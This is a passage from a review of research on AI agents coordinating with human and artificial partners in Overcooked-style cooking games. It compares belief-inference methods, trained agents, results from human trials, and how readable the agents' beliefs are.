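| Kitchen and partners | BayesBeliefAgent (GPT-4o) | BayesBeliefAgent (GPT-5.2) | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, group 1 | 1533 ± 410 | 1485 ± 340 | 1189 ± 415 | 1212 ± 193 |
| Open, group 2 | 337 ± 270 | 395 ± 234 | 360 ± 114 | 398 ± 158 |
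| Open, group 3 | 1420 ± 390 | 1360 ± 306 | 692 ± 167 | 1101 ± 321 |
| Ring, group 1 | 663 ± 468 | 705 ± 302 | 1124 ± 225 | 1019 ± 307 |
| Ring, group 2 | 231 ± 232 | 285 ± 114 | 649 ± 159 | 935 ± 298 |
| Ring, group 3 | 506 ± 161 | 470 ± 173 | 864 ± 216 | 1237 ± 308 |
| Forced Coordination, group 1 | 14 ± 21 | 0 ± 0 | 46 ± 79 | 53 ± 91 |
| Forced Coordination, group 2 | 9 ± 16 | 9 ± 16 | 64 ± 111 | 34 ± 60 |
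| Forced Coordination, group 3 | 18 ± 25 | 45 ± 40 | 54 ± 77 | 38 ± 49 |

BayesBeliefAgent beats both trained agents in the open kitchen with groups 1 and 3. With group 2, the GPT-5.2 version nearly ties with TALENTS. A trained agent scores highest in all the other settings. The gap is large in the ring, where TALENTS averages 1,064 over the three groups and BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-4o averages 467.

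BayesBeliefAgent's two leads over TALENTS would each be about three standard errors if the 20 games behind each score were independent. The leads are less certain than that because each group has only four partners, and games with the same partner tend to be similar.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of inferring subtasks, because BayesBeliefAgent also plans with a language model. Goel and colleagues see the language model as a major reason for the gap between BayesBeliefAgent and the trained agents, and it also explains part of BayesBeliefAgent's success. Without any belief about the partner, the GPT-4o version scored 1,015 with group 3 in the open kitchen, well above GAMMA's 692. Adding the belief and the interruptions raised its score above that of TALENTS as well.

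TALENTS also makes inferences about its partner, so its results are not evidence against inference in general. A more controlled test would compare the same policies with and without inference. Some studies of trained agents nearly do this.

### Recognising a learned strategy

TALENTS, described in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, learns from recorded games between artificial agents and needs no hand-written list of subtasks. One network compresses a stretch of a player's behaviour into a short list of numbers. A second network uses these numbers and the current situation to predict the player's next actions. A clustering program then sorts the lists of numbers into strategy types.

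The second network can also play the partner during training. For each practice game, the program picks a strategy type, has the network play it, and gives the agent the type's label, so the agent learns a response to each type.

With a new partner, the agent has to work out the type for itself. It starts with equal weights on all K types and updates them after each of the partner's actions:

1. weight of a type ∝ old weight × P(action | type)^η
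2. new weight = (1 − α) × weight + α / K

The learning rate η sets how strongly each action affects the estimate, and α is the share of the weight that the agent spreads evenly over all types. If η is 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step allows for a change of strategy, much as CAPIR allows for the shepherd switching ghosts. TALENTS therefore updates its estimate almost as an inverse planner does, but it gets its action probabilities from recorded play instead of a planner.

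For example, suppose there are three types, with η = 1 and α = 0.1. If the partner's action has a probability of 60% under the first type, 30% under the second and 10% under the third, the weights become 57%, 30% and 12%. The agent then plays its response to the first type.

Li and colleagues tested the second step by swapping in a different partner halfway through the game. Without that step, the agent did not recognise the change and scored lower in the second half. This suggests that tracking changes in a partner's strategy helps, at least when the changes are that abrupt.

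The table shows average scores for TALENTS, GAMMA, and a single agent trained on the same partners without strategy types. Each played with 12 artificial partners that none of the agents had met.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS scored highest in three kitchens, though it beat the single agent by only eight points in the ring kitchen. The single agent did best in Forced Coordination. Li and colleagues suggest that the players' duties there are so clearly divided that recognising a strategy adds little, and that practice with many unhelpful partners slows learning.

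These test partners were unfamiliar but not very different from the training partners, since both groups had learned from rewards for particular chores. When Li and colleagues trained TALENTS on two other kinds of partner, it scored 710 and 721 in the open kitchen instead of 842. They acknowledge that it can adapt only to partners whose behaviour resembles its training data. Bayesian inverse planning has a similar limitation, since it cannot infer a subtask that is missing from its list.

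### Choosing among trained specialists

Ni and colleagues train several specialists and use theory of mind to choose between them. They first group the training partners by how well those partners work together, then train one specialist for each group. For example, if pairs A and B each score 200 points, but score only 40 and 60 when they swap partners, their similarity is (40 + 60) / (200 + 200) = 0.25, so they probably belong in different groups.

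To choose a specialist, the agent uses networks that predict which of 44 intentions the partner has, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. These intentions are close to the subtasks that an inverse planner infers. Each group has its own network, and a general network is trained on all the groups. The agent picks the group whose network's predictions have so far been closest to the general network's, and lets that group's specialist play.

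Ni and colleagues tested this method in seven Overcooked-AI kitchens with ten artificial partners the agent had not met. The method matched or beat a single agent trained with all the training partners in six of the kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. In the difficult Counter Circuit layout, its advantage grew as they increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75.

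They also removed the selection step while keeping the specialists, and performance dropped. This is better evidence that inference helps than the comparison in Burrito, because the trained policies stayed the same. However, it seems to matter little whether the networks predict subtasks. Performance was similar when they predicted only 6 or 11 broad intentions, and only somewhat lower when they predicted single moves. Recognising a general pattern of behaviour may be enough to choose a specialist.

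The study also included an agent that chooses its specialist by a Bayesian update. This agent more often picked the same action as the teammate its partner had trained with, but its average score was lower.

### Partners that adapt

People also adjust to their partner, which can cause trouble if both players wait for the other to choose. Biswas and colleagues designed NestRL to prepare agents for such partners. It trains them in stages:

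1. The designers write fixed partners that each make one kind of salad.
2. Several followers learn to work with these fixed partners.
3. A new agent learns to work with the followers, which no longer learn.

Followers learn to wait until their partner reveals its choice. They committed to a salad after the fixed partner in 85.5% of games. The final agent learns to lead, because neither player makes progress if both wait. It committed before its partner in 79.6% of games.

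Stopping the followers' learning also prevents them from developing a private code with the final agent. Biswas and colleagues prove that such codes cannot arise if the first partners have none and each later agent learns a perfect response to all of its training partners. They define a private code as one that fails with everyone who does not share it, so an agent that cooperates perfectly with partners who have no such code cannot have one itself. Real training only approximates a perfect response, so the proof does not guarantee that trained agents will be free of private codes.

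NestRL succeeded in 82% of games with new followers. Biswas and colleagues also applied staged training to five other kinds of agent, to separate its effect from that of the network's design, and all five improved. The success rate of PACE, an agent that explores to identify its partner, rose from 56% to 83%, and another agent's rose from 35% to 92%. But the test favours staged training, because the new followers had learned in the same way as the ones the agents practised with.

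In a harder version, each follower could make only some of the salads. The final agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while it watched how the follower responded. Followers that could make that type of salad fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for the others. When the agent's first choice was incompatible with the follower, the agent switched 61% of the time. Of those games, it succeeded in 21% where it switched and in none where it did not. Overall, it succeeded in 77% of games, compared with 28% to 41% for the other agents, which did not have staged training.

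Holding the ingredient works like the dog's step into the shepherd's path, but NestRL learned this behavior through practice, without a planner that reasons about future beliefs.

### Partners who cannot do every subtask

An agent can misjudge its partner's subtask if it overestimates what the partner can do. For example, if a cook who cannot chop is standing beside the knife, Bayesian Delegation's prior would favour chopping because the knife is close. The agent may correct this belief as it observes the cook's movements, but it could make the same mistake each time it resets its belief to the prior.

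*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* proposes CE-CM, a method that estimates what a partner can do and carries the estimate from one task to the next. After each game, CE-CM takes 500 possible combinations of abilities, such as "can chop but cannot deliver". For each one, it plans the whole game for both players and compares the plan with what happened. It keeps the combinations whose plans are close enough to what happened, and infers that the partner has an ability if most of the remaining combinations include it.

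In a simulated home with 20 abilities, a simulated human could overrule the robot when the robot's action did not fit the human's plan. At first, the human overruled about 75% of the robot's actions. After five jobs, this fell below 30% when the human had few limitations and below 5% when the human had many.

The results were weaker in an Overcooked game with ten abilities. After five games, the program was still wrong about roughly two of the ten. It gave the partner fewer jobs it could not do, but two of the three kinds of partner overruled the program about as often as before. Several plans were equally good in these kitchens, so knowing a partner's abilities was not enough to predict which plan it would follow. An agent would still need to infer its partner's current subtask, but it could first rule out subtasks the partner cannot do.

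### Partners who do not act like the planner

The same study shows how an inverse planner can fail with people. Fifteen people played a total of 225 Overcooked games with a robot assistant. The screen showed them which actions they could not use, and the researchers later tested whether CE-CM could infer these restrictions from the recordings.

CE-CM rarely produced a plan that resembled a human game. It typically kept fewer than ten combinations of abilities after five games, and sometimes had no basis for updating its estimate. The researchers therefore developed a version that generates up to 50 different plans for each combination and keeps the combination if any plan is close to the human's game. This version kept between 120 and 175 combinations.

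Allowing for many plans also reduced the program's mistakes about what people could do. The share of abilities it got wrong fell from 49% to 29% for people who could not handle vegetables, and from 46% to 27% for people who could not handle plates or deliver dishes. But each group lacked three of the ten abilities, so a program that assumed they could do everything would have been wrong about only 30%. Allowing for many plans therefore corrected most of the errors caused by the planner's narrow expectations, while revealing little about what these people could not do.

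### Reasoning to different depths

Two agents can also fail because each reasons about the other in the same way. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of reasoning. A level-0 agent does not predict its partner's next action. A level-1 agent treats its partner as level 0, and a level-2 agent treats its partner as level 1.

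Cooperation works best when the agents' levels differ by exactly one. Two level-1 agents have the same problem as the Bayesian Delegation cooks who both wait at a narrow gap because each expects the other to keep moving.

Mu and colleagues tested agents based on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. In one game, two players choose A or B at the same time and earn points only if their choices differ. Each agent could see only its partner's previous choice, and both began with the same choice. Pairs whose levels differed by one earned the maximum of 75 points over 15 rounds, and all other pairs earned nothing. In a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, well-matched pairs averaged 44 to 51 steps to finish the task. Other pairs averaged 84 to 100 steps, with runs that reached the 100-step limit counted as failures.

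Their solution is an agent that estimates its partner's level by predicting the partner's next action at each of the three levels and checking which predictions were correct. One version always assumes the partner is at the level with the fewest wrong predictions. Another picks a level at random in proportion to its weight, and each wrong prediction cuts that level's weight by about 63%. If only the level-0 prediction is correct in the first round, this version has a 58% chance of picking level 0 next and a 21% chance of picking each of the others.

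Both versions performed nearly as well as a correctly matched agent when their partner's level was fixed. But when two copies of the first version played the A-or-B game, they scored zero because they kept changing their estimates in the same way. Two copies of the random version averaged 64 to 68 points because randomness broke this symmetry.

This problem matters less when more than one response works. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the game, so that two of the three choices would work whatever the partner did. They also made the language model's choices more random. With both changes, badly matched pairs earned 35 to 66 points, while well-matched pairs earned 47 to 74.

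The adaptive agents also had little advantage over an agent from population training. Across a range of partners in the symmetrical kitchen, the adaptive agents needed 48 to 49 steps on average, and the population-trained agent needed 49. Estimating the partner's level mainly corrects a problem caused by deliberate reasoning about partners.

### Real people and their imitations

Capability estimation used recordings of people, while Ni et al., Goel et al., and Mu et al. used only artificial partners. The recent tests in which people played with the agents compared trained agents with each other and did not include an inverse planner.

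Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, tested the same agents with human clones and with people. Their agent, IAD, has one level that picks a skill and another that carries it out, and it earns an extra reward for making its skills differ. They compared it with HiPT, an earlier two-level agent. The table shows average scores with a clone and with 24 people.

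| Kitchen | HiPT, clone | HiPT, people | IAD, clone | IAD, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 80 | 149 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 136 | 124 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 46 | 97 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 40 | 44 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 20 | 35 | 35 |

IAD did better than HiPT in every kitchen, both with the clone and with people, but scores with the clone were poor predictors of scores with people. Both agents scored much higher with people than with the clone in Asymmetric Advantages, and about 40% lower in Coordination Ring. Clones may therefore be useful for ranking agents before a human trial, though two agents are too few to show how reliable such rankings are.

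When paired with people, IAD scored 30% to 75% more than HiPT according to the averages in the table, though the paper's text gives a range of 22% to 47%. HiPT may not have been the strongest agent to compare with IAD, because a Fictitious Co-Play agent had outscored HiPT in all five kitchens when paired with the clone. Ahmad and colleagues left that agent out of the human trial to keep the sessions short.

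The TALENTS trial is the largest of these recent human trials, with 119 participants. Each person played a four-minute game of Burrito with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with the single agent that does not use strategy types. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either other agent. People also found TALENTS easier to work with than the single agent and trusted it more. Li and colleagues had to slow all the agents down, because people take only three or four actions a second and the agents can take ten. This made the games fairer but may have interfered with the agents' longer plans.

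Biswas and colleagues tested whether NestRL's advantage carries over to people who adapt. Twenty-five people played two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE. They delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Success rose during a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, which suggests that people and NestRL were adjusting to each other. People also rated NestRL as more adaptive. Staged training had raised PACE's success with artificial partners to about NestRL's level, but the PACE agent in this trial had not received it. The trial therefore cannot separate the benefit of staged training from other differences between the two agents.

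## What can be read from the agent's beliefs

Wang and colleagues argue that Bayesian Delegation makes it easy to find out why, for example, two cooks both walked to the same tomato, because an observer can review an agent's beliefs in the moments before it acted. They add that many policies trained by deep reinforcement learning provide no such record. As an illustration, they published the beliefs of two agents during one salad game, but they did not test whether such a record helps people understand or predict an agent.

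### The beliefs of two cooks making a salad

The record of the game in the kitchen with a bottleneck shows how each agent's probabilities for the task allocations change over time. During the first seven time steps, only the four allocations of the two chopping subtasks have a probability above zero, because the food must be chopped before anyone can plate it. An observer can therefore rule out that a cook moved in those steps because it had already started plating.

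At first, both agents are unsure who should chop the lettuce, but they come to rank the possible allocations in the same order. They also settle on one way to assemble the salad. Both give up on plating the lettuce first and instead favour plating the tomato and then adding the lettuce. (The caption describes the food as unchopped when it goes on the plate, which is presumably a slip.)

Records like this could help explain failures. Suppose that in another game cooks A and B both walk towards the tomato. The allocation that each cook considers most probable would point to the cause:

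| A's most probable allocation | B's most probable allocation | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A tomato, B lettuce | A lettuce, B tomato | They disagree about who does what |
| Both tomato | Both tomato | They are sharing the subtask |
| A tomato, B lettuce | A tomato, B lettuce | They agree, so B's route needs checking |

The table requires access to both agents' beliefs. If B were a person, an observer could see what A believed but would have to ask B.

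An observer can also trace a change in belief to particular movements, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one ratio for each action. In the corridor example, each step left multiplies the odds in favour of the tomato by about 17. If an agent became confident in the wrong subtask, a designer could find the step with the largest ratio and check whether the planner had misjudged it.

### A readable belief can be wrong or unused

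Inverse planning produces beliefs that can be read without further interpretation, because each probability is assigned to a subtask named before the game begins, such as chopping the tomato.

An agent's belief can be readable and still be wrong. If washing plates is not on its list of subtasks, the agent may be confident that its partner wants a tomato while the partner walks to the sink. A designer can still learn from this mistake that the list needs another subtask. To measure accuracy, researchers have to compare the agent's beliefs with what the partner was doing. Wang and colleagues found that the agent's beliefs agreed with those of human onlookers, but this is weaker evidence because onlookers can be wrong too.

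A belief can also be accurate without being the reason for an action. In Bayesian Delegation, the program links belief to action by making the agent always act on its most probable allocation. If a programmer changed the belief so that a different allocation became the most probable, the agent would act on that one instead.

Even here, the belief does not fully explain each movement. If the tomato and the lettuce are both to the left, the agent may step left whichever one it has chosen. It may also step back from a narrow gap because it expects its partner to come through, and an observer needs the predicted route as well as the belief to explain that step. When the agent has no possible subtask, it moves at random.

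The link between belief and action is much weaker when a language model does the planning. In BayesBeliefAgent, from Goel and colleagues, a fixed formula can use the belief to trigger an interruption, so an observer can identify which of the partner's actions caused it. The belief also goes into the language model's prompt, but the model may rely on it, misread it or ignore it. The belief-action gap shows that the agent often identifies its partner's subtask correctly and still does something unhelpful. A helpful action, such as fetching rice, doesn't prove that the model used the belief either, because the model might have chosen that action anyway.

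Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting a partner) from functional theory of mind (adapting to one). *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from failures in teams of language models, reviews earlier evidence that a model can do the first without the second. In one set of tests, leading models could report a partner's beliefs but scored 0% on hard problems that required them to act on those beliefs. Asking a language model what it thinks its partner is doing is therefore a poor way to find out why it acted.

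### Switching off a belief

A more direct test is to change only the belief and see whether the agent acts differently. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* did this with a trained agent called PIP. In the paper's version of Burrito, each player sees only a seven-by-seven window of squares, so the partner is often out of view.

PIP has a separate network that estimates where the partner is now, where it will be up to 20 steps later, and what actions it will take. This network learns from the partner's recorded positions and actions during training, but during play it has only what the agent has seen. The network passes a message to the part of the agent that chooses actions.

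The researchers set this message to zero and left the agent's observations and memory unchanged. The agent's choices changed little while the partner was in view, more once the partner had disappeared, and less again after it had been gone for a long time, when the estimate was presumably less informative. Scores also fell, most sharply with the quarter of partners that were out of view most often.

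This is good evidence that the message affects what PIP does. Some of the loss could come from giving the agent an unfamiliar input, but a second test supports the result. In the open kitchen, an agent trained without the belief network scored 182 points, compared with 249 for the full agent.

The test does not show which belief influenced the agent, because the message consists mostly of numbers from the network's internal state rather than the readable predictions. An observer could read that the partner is probably behind the counter and know that the message influenced the agent, but not know whether that prediction did. The observer would also have to infer the subtask, since PIP predicts positions and actions.

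### Predictions inside a trained agent

The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained across many partners and kitchens learns to predict the next state of the game, including the partner's position, but it has no belief about subtasks. By comparing the predicted position with the current one, the researchers could tell whether the agent expected its partner to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put.

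These predictions were above chance with people and well above chance with artificial partners. They were more accurate in games where the human and the agent scored more points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict, but another explanation may be that the agent cooperates better with people it can predict.

They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find out whether the agent's internal state held information about the partner's skill. The probe had to identify whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. It did better than chance and improved as the game went on. The same method failed with an agent that had trained across kitchens by self-play, without varied partners. When they applied the probe to games with people, the people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked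 on average.

The agent also acts differently with partners of different skill. In one situation, it is holding an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion, and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, apparently expecting the partner to add the last onion. With a less trained partner, it tends to use the upper pot to make sure at least one soup starts cooking. Across all five standard kitchens, the agent's choices in the same situation depended on the partner's training stage more than chance would explain.

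The probe may have found information about the partner's skill that the agent stores but does not use to choose a pot. Zhang and colleagues did not test this by altering the internal state to see whether the choice changed, as the test with PIP did. They also acknowledge that the internal state captures broad skill, not the partner's specific intentions. Their agent therefore provides less information about the partner's current subtask than Bayesian Delegation does.

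The method from Ni and colleagues is partly interpretable. Its networks are trained on labels from the game and give a probability for each of a set of named intentions. These probabilities determine which trained specialist plays, so an observer can see why the agent chose a specialist, but not why that specialist took a particular action, such as stepping left.

### Asking a language model about its partner

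*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to represent its partner's likely thoughts as ten lists of numbers, which people cannot read. The model produces these lists before it reasons about its own next move. During training, it learns to match them to numbers taken from a partner's actual reasoning. The partner is a copy of the same model, so the two represent text in the same way.

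To find out what the model knew, the researchers paused games of Overcooked and asked 300 multiple-choice questions of each kind. Each question had six options, so guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The table also includes a model they trained to describe the partner's reasoning in words.

| Question | Untrained model | Trained to use words | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subtask is the partner pursuing? | 53.0% | 59.3% | 62.3% |
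| What will the partner do next? | 55.3% | 61.3% | 64.0% |
| What does the partner think the agent is trying to do? | 41.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |

Training raised accuracy on questions about subtasks by about nine points, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong. The three-point lead over the model that uses words could easily be due to chance with 300 questions. The reference answers about subtasks came from asking the partner, which is a language model. The test therefore measures agreement with what the partner said it was doing, and the partner may then have done something else.

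A second test checked whether the numbers were specific to the situation. It measured how well the model could predict the partner's real reasoning from numbers based on the true situation, on a different kitchen, or on a partner trying to sabotage the game. Numbers based on the true situation gave the best prediction in 98.6% of cases. This suggests that the numbers carry information about the partner, but an observer still cannot read a subtask such as "chopping the tomato" directly from them.

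In this study, the readable model, which put its partner's reasoning into words, averaged 97.6 points in Overcooked, compared with 106.7 for ToM2Vec and 94.7 for the untrained model. Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that a description in words tends to commit the model to one possibility, while ToM2Vec's numbers can represent several at once. Bayesian Delegation avoids this problem by giving a probability to each named allocation.

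### When an agent announces its subtask

Some trained agents choose a named subtask before they act. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) introduced one called HA². Its upper level, the manager, chooses a subtask such as picking up an onion, and its lower level, the worker, carries it out. The chosen subtask directly controls the worker's movements. It shows what the agent is doing, but not why the manager chose it or what the agent thinks its partner is doing.

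*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested whether hearing or reading these subtasks helps people. The agent combined HA²'s original workers with a new manager trained by self-play. Thirty-eight people each played four 80-second games in Overcooked-AI's Counter Circuit kitchen. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 read them, and 10 heard them.

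The manager chooses a subtask at every time step, and an early trial showed that constant updates overwhelmed people. The final version gave a message at most once every six seconds, for example when the human was in the way, when the agent was about to do something essential to a soup, or when it changed subtask. A typical message was "Now I'll" followed by the subtask.

| | No explanations | Text | Audio |
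|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per game, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Explanations did not raise scores. The differences in score and in improvement could both be due to chance, and the study was large enough to detect only large effects. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster. However, people with explanations may have had more room to improve, because the averages and rates of improvement imply that they started about 18 points behind the others and were still about 4 points behind in the last game.

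The clearest result was that people who heard the agent speak felt less of a bond with it than people in either of the other groups. Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech made the agent sound like a teammate who would keep its word. The manager could choose a different subtask moments after announcing one, so an explanation could be true when given and misleading soon after. One participant in the text group complained that the agent would announce one action and then do another. Others in that group did not notice the messages until late in the experiment, which may be why text did less harm.

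The computer voice may also have put people off, since its quality varied between browsers. Most participants were experienced gamers, so the results may not apply to beginners.

The earlier studies that Fernandes and Sardinha review had mixed results. In a 2021 Minecraft task, beginners did better when the agent explained what it was doing, but experts did worse. Participants still gave higher ratings to agents that explained themselves. In a 2011 study, explanations improved people's experience of working with an agent but not the team's performance. In a 2024 Overcooked study, showing human players predictions of the agent's next moves improved coordination. A separate program made the predictions, so the method works even when nobody can read the agent's own reasoning, but training the program requires many recorded games.

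Some participants in the 2026 study wanted more than a report of the current subtask. One wanted to divide up the work and tell the agent to act differently, and another wanted it to notice human mistakes and suggest corrections. HA² has little basis for either because it has no model of what its partner is trying to do. A Bayesian Delegation agent could announce, "I think you're chopping the tomato, so I'll chop the lettuce", and a person could correct it. No study appears to have tested this with people. The agent would also need a way to use the correction and a rule against switching subtasks too often, because, like HA², it chooses its subtask again at every time step.
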